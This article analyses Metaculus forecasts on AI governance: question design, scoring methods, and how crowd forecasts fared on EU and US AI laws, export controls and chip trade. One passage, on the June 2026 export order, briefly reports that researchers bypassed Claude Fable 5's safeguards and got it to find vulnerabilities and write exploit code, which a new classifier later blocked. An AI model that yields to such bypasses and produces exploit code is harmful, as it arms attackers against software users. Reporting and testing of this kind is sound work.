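# Metaculus forecasts on AI governance and how they turned out

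## What Metaculus asks about AI governance and how to read a forecast

Metaculus is an online forecasting platform where people put probabilities on questions about future events. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin founded it. Anyone can take part, according to *Less Noise, More Truth*, the company's own account of its method. Each question has written rules, set in advance, for deciding the answer. Once the answer is clear, Metaculus settles the question and scores everyone who forecast on it. Users state their probabilities directly, rather than trading contracts whose price serves as the forecast, as they would in a prediction market. The site combines these probabilities into a single figure called the community prediction.

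Some of these questions concern AI governance, meaning the laws, regulations, international agreements and company practices that shape how people build and use AI. Predictions about policy are often too vague to prove wrong, but a Metaculus question has a deadline and a numerical forecast that readers can check afterwards. Checking is harder than it looks, mostly because the page for a settled question shows the crowd's last forecast.

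### Where the questions come from

Metaculus staff write many of the questions, but any logged-in user can propose one. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, moderators pick the best proposals and edit them for clarity. After forecasting opens, only administrators can change the text, and they try not to change the question's terms.

The main example here is *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?*, a question about the European Union's general law on AI by the users RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023). It is tagged as part of a series called Future of AI, which draws on a longer research list, *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023). That list has a section on regulation and corporate governance. Its compilers warned that some entries look like forecasting questions but nobody could ever resolve them.

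Tags group the questions by subject. Authors choose from 17 broad categories, such as Geopolitics or AI, and a language model adds narrower tags. Metaculus announced this system in March 2024, in *Streamlined, LLM-Enhanced Question Discovery*, when the site had more than 9,000 questions. The model makes mistakes, so the company asks readers to report bad tags. The foundation-models question is tagged "Regulation of AI". The governance questions discussed below come from subject searches and individual question pages, not from the full contents of any one tag, so they are a sample and surely leave some out.

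Most Metaculus questions on AI governance fall into four kinds. Questions about laws cover whether a legislature or government will adopt a rule by a certain date, such as whether the United States will have passed legislation requiring cybersecurity around AI models before 2030. Export-control questions are about chips and software crossing borders, such as whether the US would restrict exports of some generative AI software before 2026, or whether smugglers would move controlled AI chips into China through particular countries. Treaty questions are about international bodies and agreements, such as whether there will be an international agency to oversee transformative AI before 2030. The fourth kind is about the conduct of AI companies, such as whether named labs would give users a way to recognise AI-generated content before July 2024.

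Few people forecast on these questions. A Metaculus listing from June 2026 showed 59 forecasters on the cybersecurity question, 58 on the one about AI-generated content and 38 on the one about chip smuggling. By comparison, the question of when the first general AI system will arrive had about 1,900.

Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, also hosts copies of Metaculus questions. Its *Will the US enact export controls for some generative AI software* reproduces the Metaculus wording, and its copy of the question on an international agency has "[Metaculus]" in the title. These pages are useful for the questions' wording, but their percentages come from Manifold's traders and are not evidence of what the Metaculus crowd thought.

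### A question page from top to bottom

The resolution criteria on a question's page, rather than its title, determine how it resolves. Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* quotes a good example from Metaculus. The question resolves Yes if, after 31 December 2025 and before 1 January 2027, the federal government enacts a law or executive order that imposes at least one new "AI safety requirement" on a private entity developing or deploying AI models. The criteria define this as a requirement that aims to stop an AI system from doing material harm, whether through its general capabilities or through misuse. Compulsory risk assessments, safety tests and incident reports would all count, but a voluntary pledge by the same companies would not, however much it changed their behaviour.

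A question usually has a background section as well as resolution criteria, and the criteria apply if the two conflict. Some terms have a fixed meaning across the site. For example, "before 2026" means before midnight UTC at the start of 1 January 2026.

The foundation-models question opened on 10 October 2023 and was scheduled to accept forecasts until 31 December 2025, but Metaculus resolved it on 12 July 2024. Scheduled and actual dates often differ like this, and the difference matters for the scores. The page also shows the number of forecasters, which is 92 for this question. That number includes everyone who ever made a forecast, even people who made one in the first week and never updated it.

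The community prediction comes next, here 99%, with the resolution, here Yes, beside it. Only administrators can resolve a question. Besides Yes and No, they can choose "Ambiguous" or "Annulled", neither of which counts towards anyone's score. "Ambiguous" means that nobody can establish what happened. "Annulled", available since April 2023, means that the facts are clear but the question's terms were incomplete or an assumption behind it failed.

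Under the Metaculus FAQ, administrators should annul a question that has no clear mechanism for resolving No, even if a qualifying event occurs. Otherwise, shrewd users would learn that such questions can only resolve Yes or be annulled, and would raise their forecasts. The rule is particularly relevant to governance because some questions concern hidden conduct, such as smuggling, and proving that something did not happen takes a lot of research.

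Scores come at the end of the main content. Many pages also have a panel below or beside it that lists similar questions with their current community predictions. A stored copy of one page can therefore show the forecasts for several other questions on the date it was saved.

### How the community prediction works

Metaculus takes only the most recent forecast from each person and ranks these from oldest to newest. It gives newer forecasts more weight, with the weight of the forecast in position *n* proportional to e^√n. For a yes/no question, the community prediction is the weighted median, the probability with half the total weight on either side. If *N* people have forecast on a question, about √N of them have to update their forecasts before the community prediction changes much. For the foundation-models question, which has 92 forecasters, that means nine or ten people.

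The community prediction can also move when nobody has changed their mind. By default, a forecast expires after a tenth of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster renews it. In the FAQ's example, three forecasters are at 80%, 60% and 20%, so the median is 60%. When the forecaster at 60% withdraws, the community prediction drops to 50%.

Metaculus leaves bots out of the calculation unless the question's page indicates otherwise, as it does for some governance questions. Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025), on whether US reporting rules for such models would still be in place at the end of 2025, opened and closed on 1 November 2025. A copy of the page made after the question closed shows 15% from 106 forecasters, with bots included and no weighting by recency. A panel on the same page lists another question with the same title,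 at 5% from 43 forecasters, so anyone quoting the Metaculus forecast would have to specify which question they mean.

Older articles sometimes cite a different number, the "Metaculus prediction", which came from a model that calibrated each user's forecasts and weighted them by that user's track record. The community prediction does not take track records into account. Metaculus deprecated the Metaculus prediction in November 2024. It seems to have been only slightly more accurate than the simpler median. On questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score, an error measure explained below, was 0.107, against 0.108 for the median.

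### Why the last forecast is a poor test

The question was correctly resolved as Yes, so at face value the 99% forecast looks like excellent foresight. The question concerned foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many different tasks, and the final Act regulates them as "general-purpose AI models". Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024) found that providers of models with "systemic risk" must carry out evaluations, mitigate risks, report incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. Other general-purpose models face only one substantive requirement, on copyright.

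In the autumn of 2023, though, the outcome was still very uncertain. About a month after the question opened, negotiations broke down over this point. Meyer (2023) reported in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that Germany, France and Italy, the three largest EU economies, had rejected binding rules for foundation models. That same month, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, interviewed Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament. Zenner recalled that when he left the room, he would have put the chances of passage at "maybe 0% or 10%".

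The negotiators reached a deal in December. The EU passed the Act on 21 May 2024, and Metaculus resolved a separate question, *When will the EU pass the AI Act?* (PhilippSchoenegger, 2021), to that date. Administrators resolved the foundation-models question more than seven weeks later, by which time a forecaster could look up the answer in the text of the law.

The 99% therefore reflects news that people on Metaculus had already read. It would be the same whether the crowd had been at 30% or 90% in November 2023. The copy that shows it includes news links from as late as 13 October 2025, fifteen months after the resolution. Assessing the crowd's foresight requires a dated copy from before the December deal, ideally from the weeks of the deadlock.

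Questions that end in No have the same defect in a milder form. If no bill has moved as the deadline approaches, the probability falls towards zero mostly because little time is left. A forecast of 1% with a few weeks left is correct, but it is little guide to what the crowd believed two years earlier. A fair comparison uses forecasts from a date chosen without regard to the outcome, such as one year before the deadline.

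### The scores

Two measures recur in what follows. The Brier score is the squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here *p* is the probability given to Yes, and *o* is 1 if the answer was Yes and 0 if it was No. Lower is better, and a permanent 50% earns 0.25. Metaculus's own yes/no baseline score uses a logarithm:

Baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ q)

Here *q* is the forecast probability of the actual outcome, so *q* = *p* after a Yes and 1 − *p* after a No. Higher scores are better, and a 50% forecast scores zero.

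| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Baseline score |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0001 | +99 |
| 80% | 0.04 | +68 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.56 | −100 |
| 10% | 0.81 | −232 |
| 1% | 0.98 | −564 |

Both are "proper" scores, meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, somebody who thinks an event is 80% likely can expect a baseline score of +28 from forecasting 80%, but only +21 from forecasting 90% and −34 from 99%. The two scores treat confident mistakes differently. If an event happens after one forecaster put it at 1% and another at 0.1%, the lowest figure the site allows, their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.98 and 0.998, but their baseline scores are −564 and −897. Metaculus prefers the logarithmic score for this reason, since it wants to forecast rare events with large consequences.

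Question 39233, Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025), provides a check on the formula. It asked whether the crowd's forecast on another question, about mandatory safety checks for AI models in the US, would rise above 35% by late August 2025. On 18 August 2025, 46 forecasters together gave this a 30% probability. The answer was No, so they had given the actual outcome a 70% probability. The formula gives 100 × (1 + log₂ 0.70) = 48.5, which matches the score on the page. The Brier score would be 0.09.

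The calculation works out exactly because 48.5 is a spot score, which Metaculus calculates from the forecast at a single moment, by default when the site first reveals the community prediction. A historian can work backwards from a spot score to the probability at that moment, even if no copy of the page from that day survives.

Ordinary scores are averaged over the whole period from a question's opening to its scheduled close, with each forecast weighted by how long it stood. In the FAQ's example, a question runs for five days and resolves Yes. A user makes no forecast on the first day, forecasts 40% on the second and 70% on the third, keeps it at 70% on the fourth, and moves to 80% on the fifth. The daily scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, which average +27.

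If a question resolves early, the remaining days each score zero. This stops people from gaming questions that can only resolve early in one direction, but it makes some scores look odd. For example, the foundation-models question was live for 276 of its scheduled 813 days, so a forecaster who entered 99% in the first minute and kept it there would have earned about +33.

Because Metaculus averages scores over time, a score can also show whether earlier forecasts were higher or lower than the last one. Question 421, Metaculus' *Will the European Parliament pass rules granting AI personhood, among other provisions?* (2017), opened on 13 January 2017 and closed on 1 February with the crowd of 26 at 25%. It resolved Yes. A constant 25% would have scored −100, but the score Metaculus displays is −142.4, which is what a constant 19% would have earned. The crowd therefore spent much of those weeks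 below 25%. Its forecast need not have been steady, since half the time at 25% and half at 14% would give about the same score. On Metaculus' *Will the EU Parliament endorse a negotiating mandate for the AI Act* (2023), which also resolved Yes, the crowd ended at 62%. A constant 62% would have scored +31, but the actual score was +36.6, so the crowd must have been above 62% for some of the time.

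The personhood page also lists a peer score of +16.5. A peer score compares a forecast with everyone else's on the same question. It is 100 times the difference between the natural logarithm of *q* and the average of that logarithm over the other forecasters. Peer scores sum to zero across all participants. The crowd's median did badly on this question but still beat the typical forecaster, which is common because a median filters out the most extreme individual errors.

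Still, the 25% on question 421 is more of a real forecast than the 99% on the foundation models, because forecasting ended fifteen days before the Parliament voted on 16 February 2017, when the result was not yet known. The question's title is misleading, though, because no AI system became a legal person when the Parliament passed the text. Zevenbergen and colleagues (2018) describe it as a non-legislative resolution that called on the European Commission to explore liability for robots and AI, and raised the possibility of legal personhood.

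## Forecasts on new AI laws in the United States and Europe

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called in Washington for a licence requirement for training large AI models. The next day Metaculus opened a question on whether the US or California would introduce one before 2026. Other questions from that month had the same deadline, including whether the US would limit how much computing capacity a person or company may have, and whether it would require large buyers of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips used to train AI) to report their usage. The next section covers the rest, on exports and joint statements by AI labs.

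### Compute limits, licences and GPU reporting

Manifold's copies of these three questions include the background text but not the full resolution criteria. Manifold's *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* explains that it includes California because most of the leading labs have their headquarters there and the state tends to regulate more than others. Manifold's *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity* compares a limit on compute to the rules on possessing weapons or chemicals, and notes that concerns about cryptocurrency or the environment could also lead to such a limit.

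Only the compute question has a recorded resolution among the three. Copies of Metaculus' *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity* (2023) from December 2024 and October 2025 show a community prediction of 0.1%, and a copy from 4 June 2026 shows that Metaculus resolved it No. The forecasters were right, but a cap on private computing capacity would have been a drastic step, and no dated copy shows what they predicted in 2023, when the idea was new. In the June 2026 copy, forecasters still gave a 39.9% chance of restrictions before 2050 on a separate question.

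Licences to train large AI models looked more plausible for longer. Metaculus' *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* (2023) stood at 14% on 21 November 2024, according to a side panel on Metaculus' *Will a US court fine, or order a company to pay*. Another copy, dated either October 2024 or March 2025, shows 10% from 43 forecasters. The forecast was down to 0.1% by October 2025 and was still there on 24 November. It fell partly because the question had only weeks left. California had also just passed its main law on frontier AI (the most capable models), SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but not to obtain a licence. No copy shows how Metaculus resolved the licence question.

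In September 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring quarterly reports on AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and on computing clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second (Akin Gump, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, 2024). LawAI, a legal research institute, noted that the rule also covered companies planning to build or acquire such clusters. The 34 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US require purchasers of large numbers of GPUs to report* put the chance at 21.1% on 24 December 2024, with a range of 12% to 25%.

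That seems a reasonable figure for a rule that was still a draft a month before a change of government. It was also unclear whether the rule would have counted. The question's title refers to reporting usage, and the background in Manifold's *Will the US require purchasers of large numbers of GPUs to report* discusses tracking chips through their firmware (built-in software) or at the data centre. A company could report that it planned to buy a cluster without disclosing how it then used the chips.

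The proposed rule was based on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump repealed on his first day in office, according to Lawfare. That day, 20 January 2025, Metaculus administrators annulled a related question, *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), about whether the government would find that a model had passed the 10²⁶ threshold. Its 32 forecasters had put the probability at 90%. The timing suggests that the question had relied on reports made under Biden's order. There is no later forecast or resolution on record for the GPU reporting question.

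### The workshop of spring 2023

Metaculus had put similar questions to a much smaller group that spring, at a two-day workshop on US policies that might reduce existential risk from AI. It held the workshop with the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind an open letter calling for a six-month pause in leading AI development. According to Will Aldred's report for Metaculus, the roughly 20 participants were a mix of the company's professional forecasters and specialists in AI or policy. They started from four scenarios for 2030, identified developments that might lead to each one, and worked in teams on forecasting questions about those developments. On average, only five or six people forecast on each question. The published figures are medians, so some may be a single participant's number, and Aldred rates them as having "low to moderate resilience".

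Workshop participants gave limits on compute capacity by 2027 and required reporting of large training runs by 2026 a 15% chance each. They gave a 7% chance each to a requirement by 2028 for firmware updates that track chip usage, and to rules by 2027 on access to APIs (the interfaces through which one program calls another). They were interested in API rules because they feared that AI agents might improve themselves by repeatedly calling the underlying model.

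Participants also thought compute restrictions by 2025 were more likely if a "moderate" AI catastrophe came first, giving them a 30% chance in that case and 10% otherwise. The bar for such a catastrophe was low, since a public statement of concern by a senior minister or head of state from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have been enough. They gave such a catastrophe an 80% chance of happening by 2030.

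The forecast on reporting now looks the least accurate. In October 2023, about six months after the workshop, Biden's executive order told the Commerce Department to require developers to report on their largest training runs. The workshop report gives no resolution criteria, so it is impossible to tell whether the order would have counted, particularly since it was revoked before 2026. Still, 15% looks too low for a policy that the White House adopted within months. The participants were much less confident of a No on compute limits than the public crowd was in December 2024, but they forecast a year and a half earlier and for a later deadline.

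The public questions probably share an origin with those developed by the workshop's organisers, though no document establishes this. The two sets cover nearly the same policies. The workshop report also dates from the same few weeks as the public questions, since it mentions the open letter's first five weeks of signatures and plans for another workshop in June. The users will_aldred and NMorrison, who wrote the foundation-models question that autumn, are evidently the report's author and his colleague Nate Morrison. Dan Schwarz, whom the report thanks for feedback, appears to be the user dschwarz in *Will the U.S. have passed legislation that requires cybersecurity around AI models*. However, the report does not mention the public questions, and the copies of those questions do not name their authors. The deadlines also differ, and the licence question's background cites a speech from the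 day before it opened.

### Federal legislation

The broadest US question asked whether the country would "pass a federal bill on AI regulation" before 1 January 2026. Its forecasts survive in the side panels of other Metaculus pages. The crowd forecast was 5% on 18 August and 9 September 2025, 2% on 14 October, and 1% on 15 October and 3 November. Much of the decline reflects the shrinking time left for a bill to pass. If the chance had been spread evenly over the remaining days, 5% in mid-August would have fallen to about 3% by mid-October and 2% by early November. The listed number of forecasters fell from 162 in October to 126 in November. This count should never fall, so Metaculus must have counted differently in different copies of these pages.

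Congress had already passed a law that mentions AI, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images. If it had met the question's criteria, administrators should have resolved the question Yes that month. Three months later the question was still open and the crowd forecast was 5%, so neither the administrators nor the forecasters seem to have thought the Act counted.

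The side panels do not give the criteria, but a similar question on another platform made the same distinction. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* required provisions that explicitly regulate AI systems, models or development, and its background text excluded the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

The Act is the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), in both the January edition and the 3 August update. This suggests that the Metaculus question should resolve No. But Steptoe, a law firm, tracks only selected topics and could have left out an AI clause in a larger law. No copy of the question shows an official resolution.

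Forecasters had thought a narrower law far more likely. In December 2024, the question by dschwarz on legislation requiring cybersecurity around AI models before 2026 stood at 56% with 57 forecasters. By October 2025, Metaculus' *Will the U.S. have passed legislation that requires cybersecurity around AI models* (2023) showed 10%. Most of the drop could come from the passing of time, since a steady monthly chance that starts at 56% with a year to go would be down to about 15% by mid-October. The 56% is harder to explain, given that the incoming administration wanted less regulation. The October figures also seem inconsistent. A federal law on AI cybersecurity would surely be a federal bill on AI regulation, yet forecasters gave the first 10% and the second 1% or 2%. Either the cybersecurity question has looser criteria or the two groups of forecasters disagreed. The outcome of the cybersecurity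 question is not on record either.

Congress came closer to restricting AI regulation than to passing any. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Senators cannot filibuster a budget bill of this type, but the Byrd Rule restricts provisions that have little to do with the budget, as Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) explains. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July, by 99 votes to 1 according to State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America*. Trump signed the bill without it three days later, as Manifold's *Will federal legislation pre-empt CA SB 53 by Nov 2028* records.

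Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025) opened on 30 June, the day before the Senate vote. It would resolve Yes if the Act contained a moratorium of at least five years and became law before July 2026. The only dated copy of the question, from 9 September, shows a forecast of 0.1% from 19 forecasters. The Act had been signed without such a moratorium more than two months earlier, so this copy doesn't show whether anyone foresaw the vote. It also shows no resolution, although the answer had to be No.

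### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047, the bill that mattered most to AI developers in the summer of 2024, would have imposed safety and testing duties on developers of large models. The criteria for the Metaculus question, reproduced in Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will California Senate Bill 1047*, required the legislature to pass the bill and the governor to sign it before 1 October 2024. But a California bill can also become law if the governor neither signs nor vetoes it by the deadline. If that had happened, the question would have resolved No even though its title asked whether SB 1047 would be enacted.

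Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. According to Moody's, he objected that it concentrated on large models and ignored the risks from smaller ones. He set up a working group on AI policy instead, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. SB 53 followed a year later.

Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047* resolved No, but it is unknown whether forecasters there expected that result, because the stored copy has no forecast history and no copy from before the veto shows the community prediction. The question would have been a good test, with a close deadline, clear criteria and a single decision-maker. The nearest substitute is Manifold's version, which traded at 23% on 20 September, as seen on Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047*. Those traders leaned towards the correct outcome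 nine days before the veto.

### Europe

The question on when the EU would pass the AI Act, written by PhilippSchoenegger, is the oldest of the European ones and opened on 21 December 2021. The crowd's last median was 30 May 2024, nine days after the correct answer of 21 May. Like the 99% forecast on foundation models, that median dates from well after the deal of December 2023. A median from 2022 would show whether the 55 forecasters expected the law to take two years or five, but no copy of the page showing one has turned up. The surviving copy doesn't include a spot score from which to calculate it.

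Before the EU's institutions could negotiate the final text of the AI Act, the European Parliament had to endorse its own version, called its negotiating mandate. On 3 June 2023, Metaculus asked whether it would do so before 16 June. The combined forecast from 33 forecasters was 62%, with a range of 58% to 70%. The Parliament endorsed the mandate on 14 June. Forecasters leaned towards the correct outcome but were hesitant, even though the vote was already scheduled. The combined forecast's peer score was only +0.7, so it was hardly better than the typical participant's forecast.

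The third European question, Metaculus' *Will the European Commission designate at least one general-purpose AI (GPAI) model* (2025), asked whether the Commission would designate a model as having "systemic risk" by 31 December 2025. Under the Act, the Commission can designate a model by its own decision, but a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have systemic risk without designation, and its provider has to notify the Commission. The strictest duties could therefore apply to several models even if the Commission designated none.

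The question was open only from 18 to 19 November 2025. Its 85 forecasters, including bots, ended at 35%, with every forecast counting equally. That is high for a formal decision within six weeks, and some forecasters may have had the automatic route in mind. There is no second forecast to compare it with, and no copy of the question shows the outcome.

### Questions still open

One long-running Metaculus question is whether a federal law, regulation or executive order will mandate safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029, the last day of Trump's term. The crowd forecast was 35% in August and early September 2025, but had fallen to 25% by 11 October. The passing of a few weeks cannot explain the drop, since more than three years remained, and no federal decision in that period obviously explains it. About 110 people had forecast on the question, so changes by ten or eleven of them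 could have been enough. On 5 June 2026, the date of the latest figure, the forecast was back at 35%, with 167 forecasters.

The side panels that show these two figures also list related questions. The autumn figures come from sandman (2025), *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation*, and from other Metaculus pages of that month. The later figures come from Metaculus' *Will global-catastrophic-risk-focused evaluation of certain AI systems by accredited bodies become mandatory*.

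| Question | October 2025 | 5 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal safety checks mandated before 20 January 2029 | 25% | 35% |
| Formal US government veto on deploying frontier AI before 2028 | 10% | 30% |
| Frontier model released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation | 60% | 75% |
| US law regulating powerful open-source AI more tightly than closed AI before 2028 | 72% | 33% |
| US legislation requiring cybersecurity around AI models before 2030 | 85% | 85% |
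| Evaluation for global catastrophic risks by accredited bodies mandatory in the US before 2035 | 45% | 45% |

The forecast chance of a government veto tripled, and the forecast chance of a release without outside evaluation also rose. Both changes make sense if forecasters expect the government to involve itself directly with the labs rather than require independent tests. The open-source forecast is harder to trust because it rose from 30% in November 2024 to 72%, then fell to 33%, with only about 70 forecasters and no law to explain either change.

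The federal government's attitude changed between those two dates. More powerful models had alarmed some federal officials, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), and at the start of June Trump signed an executive order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Participants in the 2023 workshop had predicted something like this, with a scare making policy possible, but the order was milder than they had imagined. The review of advanced models before release is voluntary, and the government has up to 30 days to complete it, down from 90 in an earlier draft.

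That last point decides the question on a US AI safety statute or executive order in 2026, which requires a new obligation on private developers or deployers. Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* reproduces a further condition that the obligation must apply because of a model's general capability, not because of a particular use or audience. Rules on privacy, copyright and federal procurement do not count. The June order might have met the capability condition. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reported that it tells federal departments to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities, which would determine the "covered frontier models". But the departments must do the testing, and developers may decline to give access.

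The government did impose a compulsory measure in the same month, which the Brennan Center (2026) described as a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. According to Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026*, this was a Commerce Department directive under export-control powers, so it was neither a statute nor an executive order. The White House accord with AI companies in September 2026 doesn't qualify either, because its commitments are voluntary.

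A federal AI law looked no closer that summer. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a framework for one on 4 June, but only as a draft for comment before formal introduction, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026).

The latest Metaculus figure for the 2026 question, and the only dated one, is 21% from 820 forecasters on 26 July. The unusually large crowd probably comes from the annual prediction contest of the blog Astral Codex Ten (the "ACX" in Manifold's title). On the question's page, Metaculus lists the "watered down" order among the factors that lower the probability. Among those that raise it, Metaculus lists a news report that the administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of a new model, although a request would not meet the criteria either. The question was still open almost two months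 after Trump signed the June order, so administrators had not counted that order as a Yes.

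## Forecasts on export controls, treaties and the conduct of AI labs

In May 2023, Metaculus also asked whether the US would enact export controls on some generative AI software before 2026. The question is unusually hard to settle because the government issued a control that might qualify, then announced that it would not enforce it.

### Export controls on generative AI

According to the background text in Manifold's copy of the question, American companies in 2023 could sell AI services such as document writing and image generation to businesses worldwide. The US had restricted semiconductor exports to China in October 2022, and policymakers might extend similar controls to software, according to the same text. On 22 December 2024, the Metaculus forecast was 75% from 73 forecasters, with a range of 53% to 80%.

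About three weeks later, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule dealt mainly with chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of the largest closed-weight models. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement but gave no timeline, according to CSET's *Government Updates*. The rule was still formally in place that autumn, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls*.

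No copy of the Metaculus question shows how administrators resolved it or why, and the answer depends on what "enact" means. If it means issuing a binding rule, the answer would be Yes, because the Diffusion Rule took effect in January 2025 and a later decision not to enforce it doesn't change that. The RAND question about controls by July 2026 explicitly uses this reading, counting a rule as "implemented" if its effective date is before the deadline, even if enforcement comes later.

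The question resolves No only if "enact" means putting controls into practice. In practice, no company ever had to get a licence under the rule's section on model weights. A very strict reader might insist on an act of Congress, but that seems wrong because the chip controls in the question's background also came from the Commerce Department.

It is also unclear whether model weights count as "software". The examples in the question's background are services that customers buy, and a rule on weights doesn't restrict those sales. The rule also classified weights under 4E091, and in the US export-control list E stands for technology and D for software. Still, weights are the core of any generative AI product, so it would be odd to dismiss the rule for this reason alone.

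The forecast was still 65% around 11 September 2025, according to a side panel on *Will the US restrict Chinese AI developers' access to US cloud compute* (will_aldred, 2024). If forecasters had been waiting for a new control, the forecast should have fallen from 75% to about 34% by then as time passed. Most of the 65% therefore probably reflected an expectation that administrators would accept the Diffusion Rule. But the administrators had left the question open for eight months after the rule took effect, so either they had doubts or nobody had asked them.

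Manifold's traders put their version at 80% in July 2025, but another Manifold page shows it had dropped to 4% by 17 December. The drop points towards No, although the market was so small that one or two people could have caused it. The outcome will make a large difference to the crowd's record, because a constant forecast of 75% over the question's full life would get a baseline score of +58 after a Yes and −100 after a No.

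### The order of June 2026

The federal ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5 restricted access to a generative AI service, but it came more than five months after the deadline. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

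On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the US and those on the company's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected that the letter ordering the suspension gave no specifics about the security concern and that other public models could find the same flaws.

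*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the Commerce Department's June order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the order also differed legally from the Diffusion Rule. That rule had covered weights, which a company exports by sending a copy abroad, while the order covered the models themselves and treated letting a foreigner use them over the internet as an export. The department had taken the opposite view of remote access to software in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none. An Anthropic customer with employees in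 Canada sued to overturn the order.

The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most powerful models so officials could test them before release. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

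If the 2023 question had run for another year, this order would have been a stronger reason to resolve it Yes than the Diffusion Rule, because it stopped foreigners from using a commercial AI service. But forecasters could still have disputed whether a letter to one company counts as "enacting" export controls.

### Foreign access, cloud computing and chips

The June order matches another question from May 2023 much more closely. *Will the US restrict access outside the US to some APIs* (2023) asked whether the US would restrict foreign access to generative AI through APIs before 2026. In October 2025, 93 forecasters put the chance at 1.9%, down from 22% among 48 forecasters in a copy of the Metaculus page from the previous winter. The passing of time explains only part of the drop, since a 22% chance spread evenly over the remaining months would still have left about 5% in October.

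No copy of the question shows its official resolution, but if the June 2026 order was the first of its kind, as Greenberg Traurig believed, the forecasters were right to doubt that a restriction would arrive by the deadline. Still, anyone who read the 1.9% as the chance of such a restriction in the near future would have been misled, because the US imposed one eight months later.

Metaculus' *Will the US restrict use of generative AI via API before 2026?* divided such restrictions by scope. In December 2024, when only 13 people had forecast, it showed a 35% chance that the US would deny access to some entities, 12% for a ban covering up to 99 countries and 7% for a ban on everyone outside the US with licences available. By November 2025, the first two figures had fallen to 4% and 2%. Forecasters expected any restriction to target particular customers, but the 2026 order covered two models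 from one company and applied to foreigners everywhere.

The crowd did well on whether the US would restrict Chinese AI developers' access to American cloud computing before 2025. It gave this an 11% chance in September 2024, according to a side panel on haukurth's *Will the United States place restrictions on compute capacity before 2050?* The final forecast was 1%, and the cloud computing question resolved No.

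Forecasters were much less sure about trade in chips. Metaculus' *Will a Chinese firm make a large order of U.S. or U.S.-allied* (2024) asked whether a Chinese firm would place a large order for American or allied AI chips before 2027. The 29 forecasters ended at 50%, with a range of 22% to 75%, and the question resolved Yes ahead of schedule. No copy of the question identifies the order that decided it or gives the minimum size of a "large" order.

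The baseline score was −11.3, the same as a constant forecast of 46% would have received over the question's full scheduled period. The question resolved early, so the forecast must have been below 46% for at least part of the time it was open. The crowd still did slightly better than its typical member, with a peer score of +4.0.

### Treaties between the US and China

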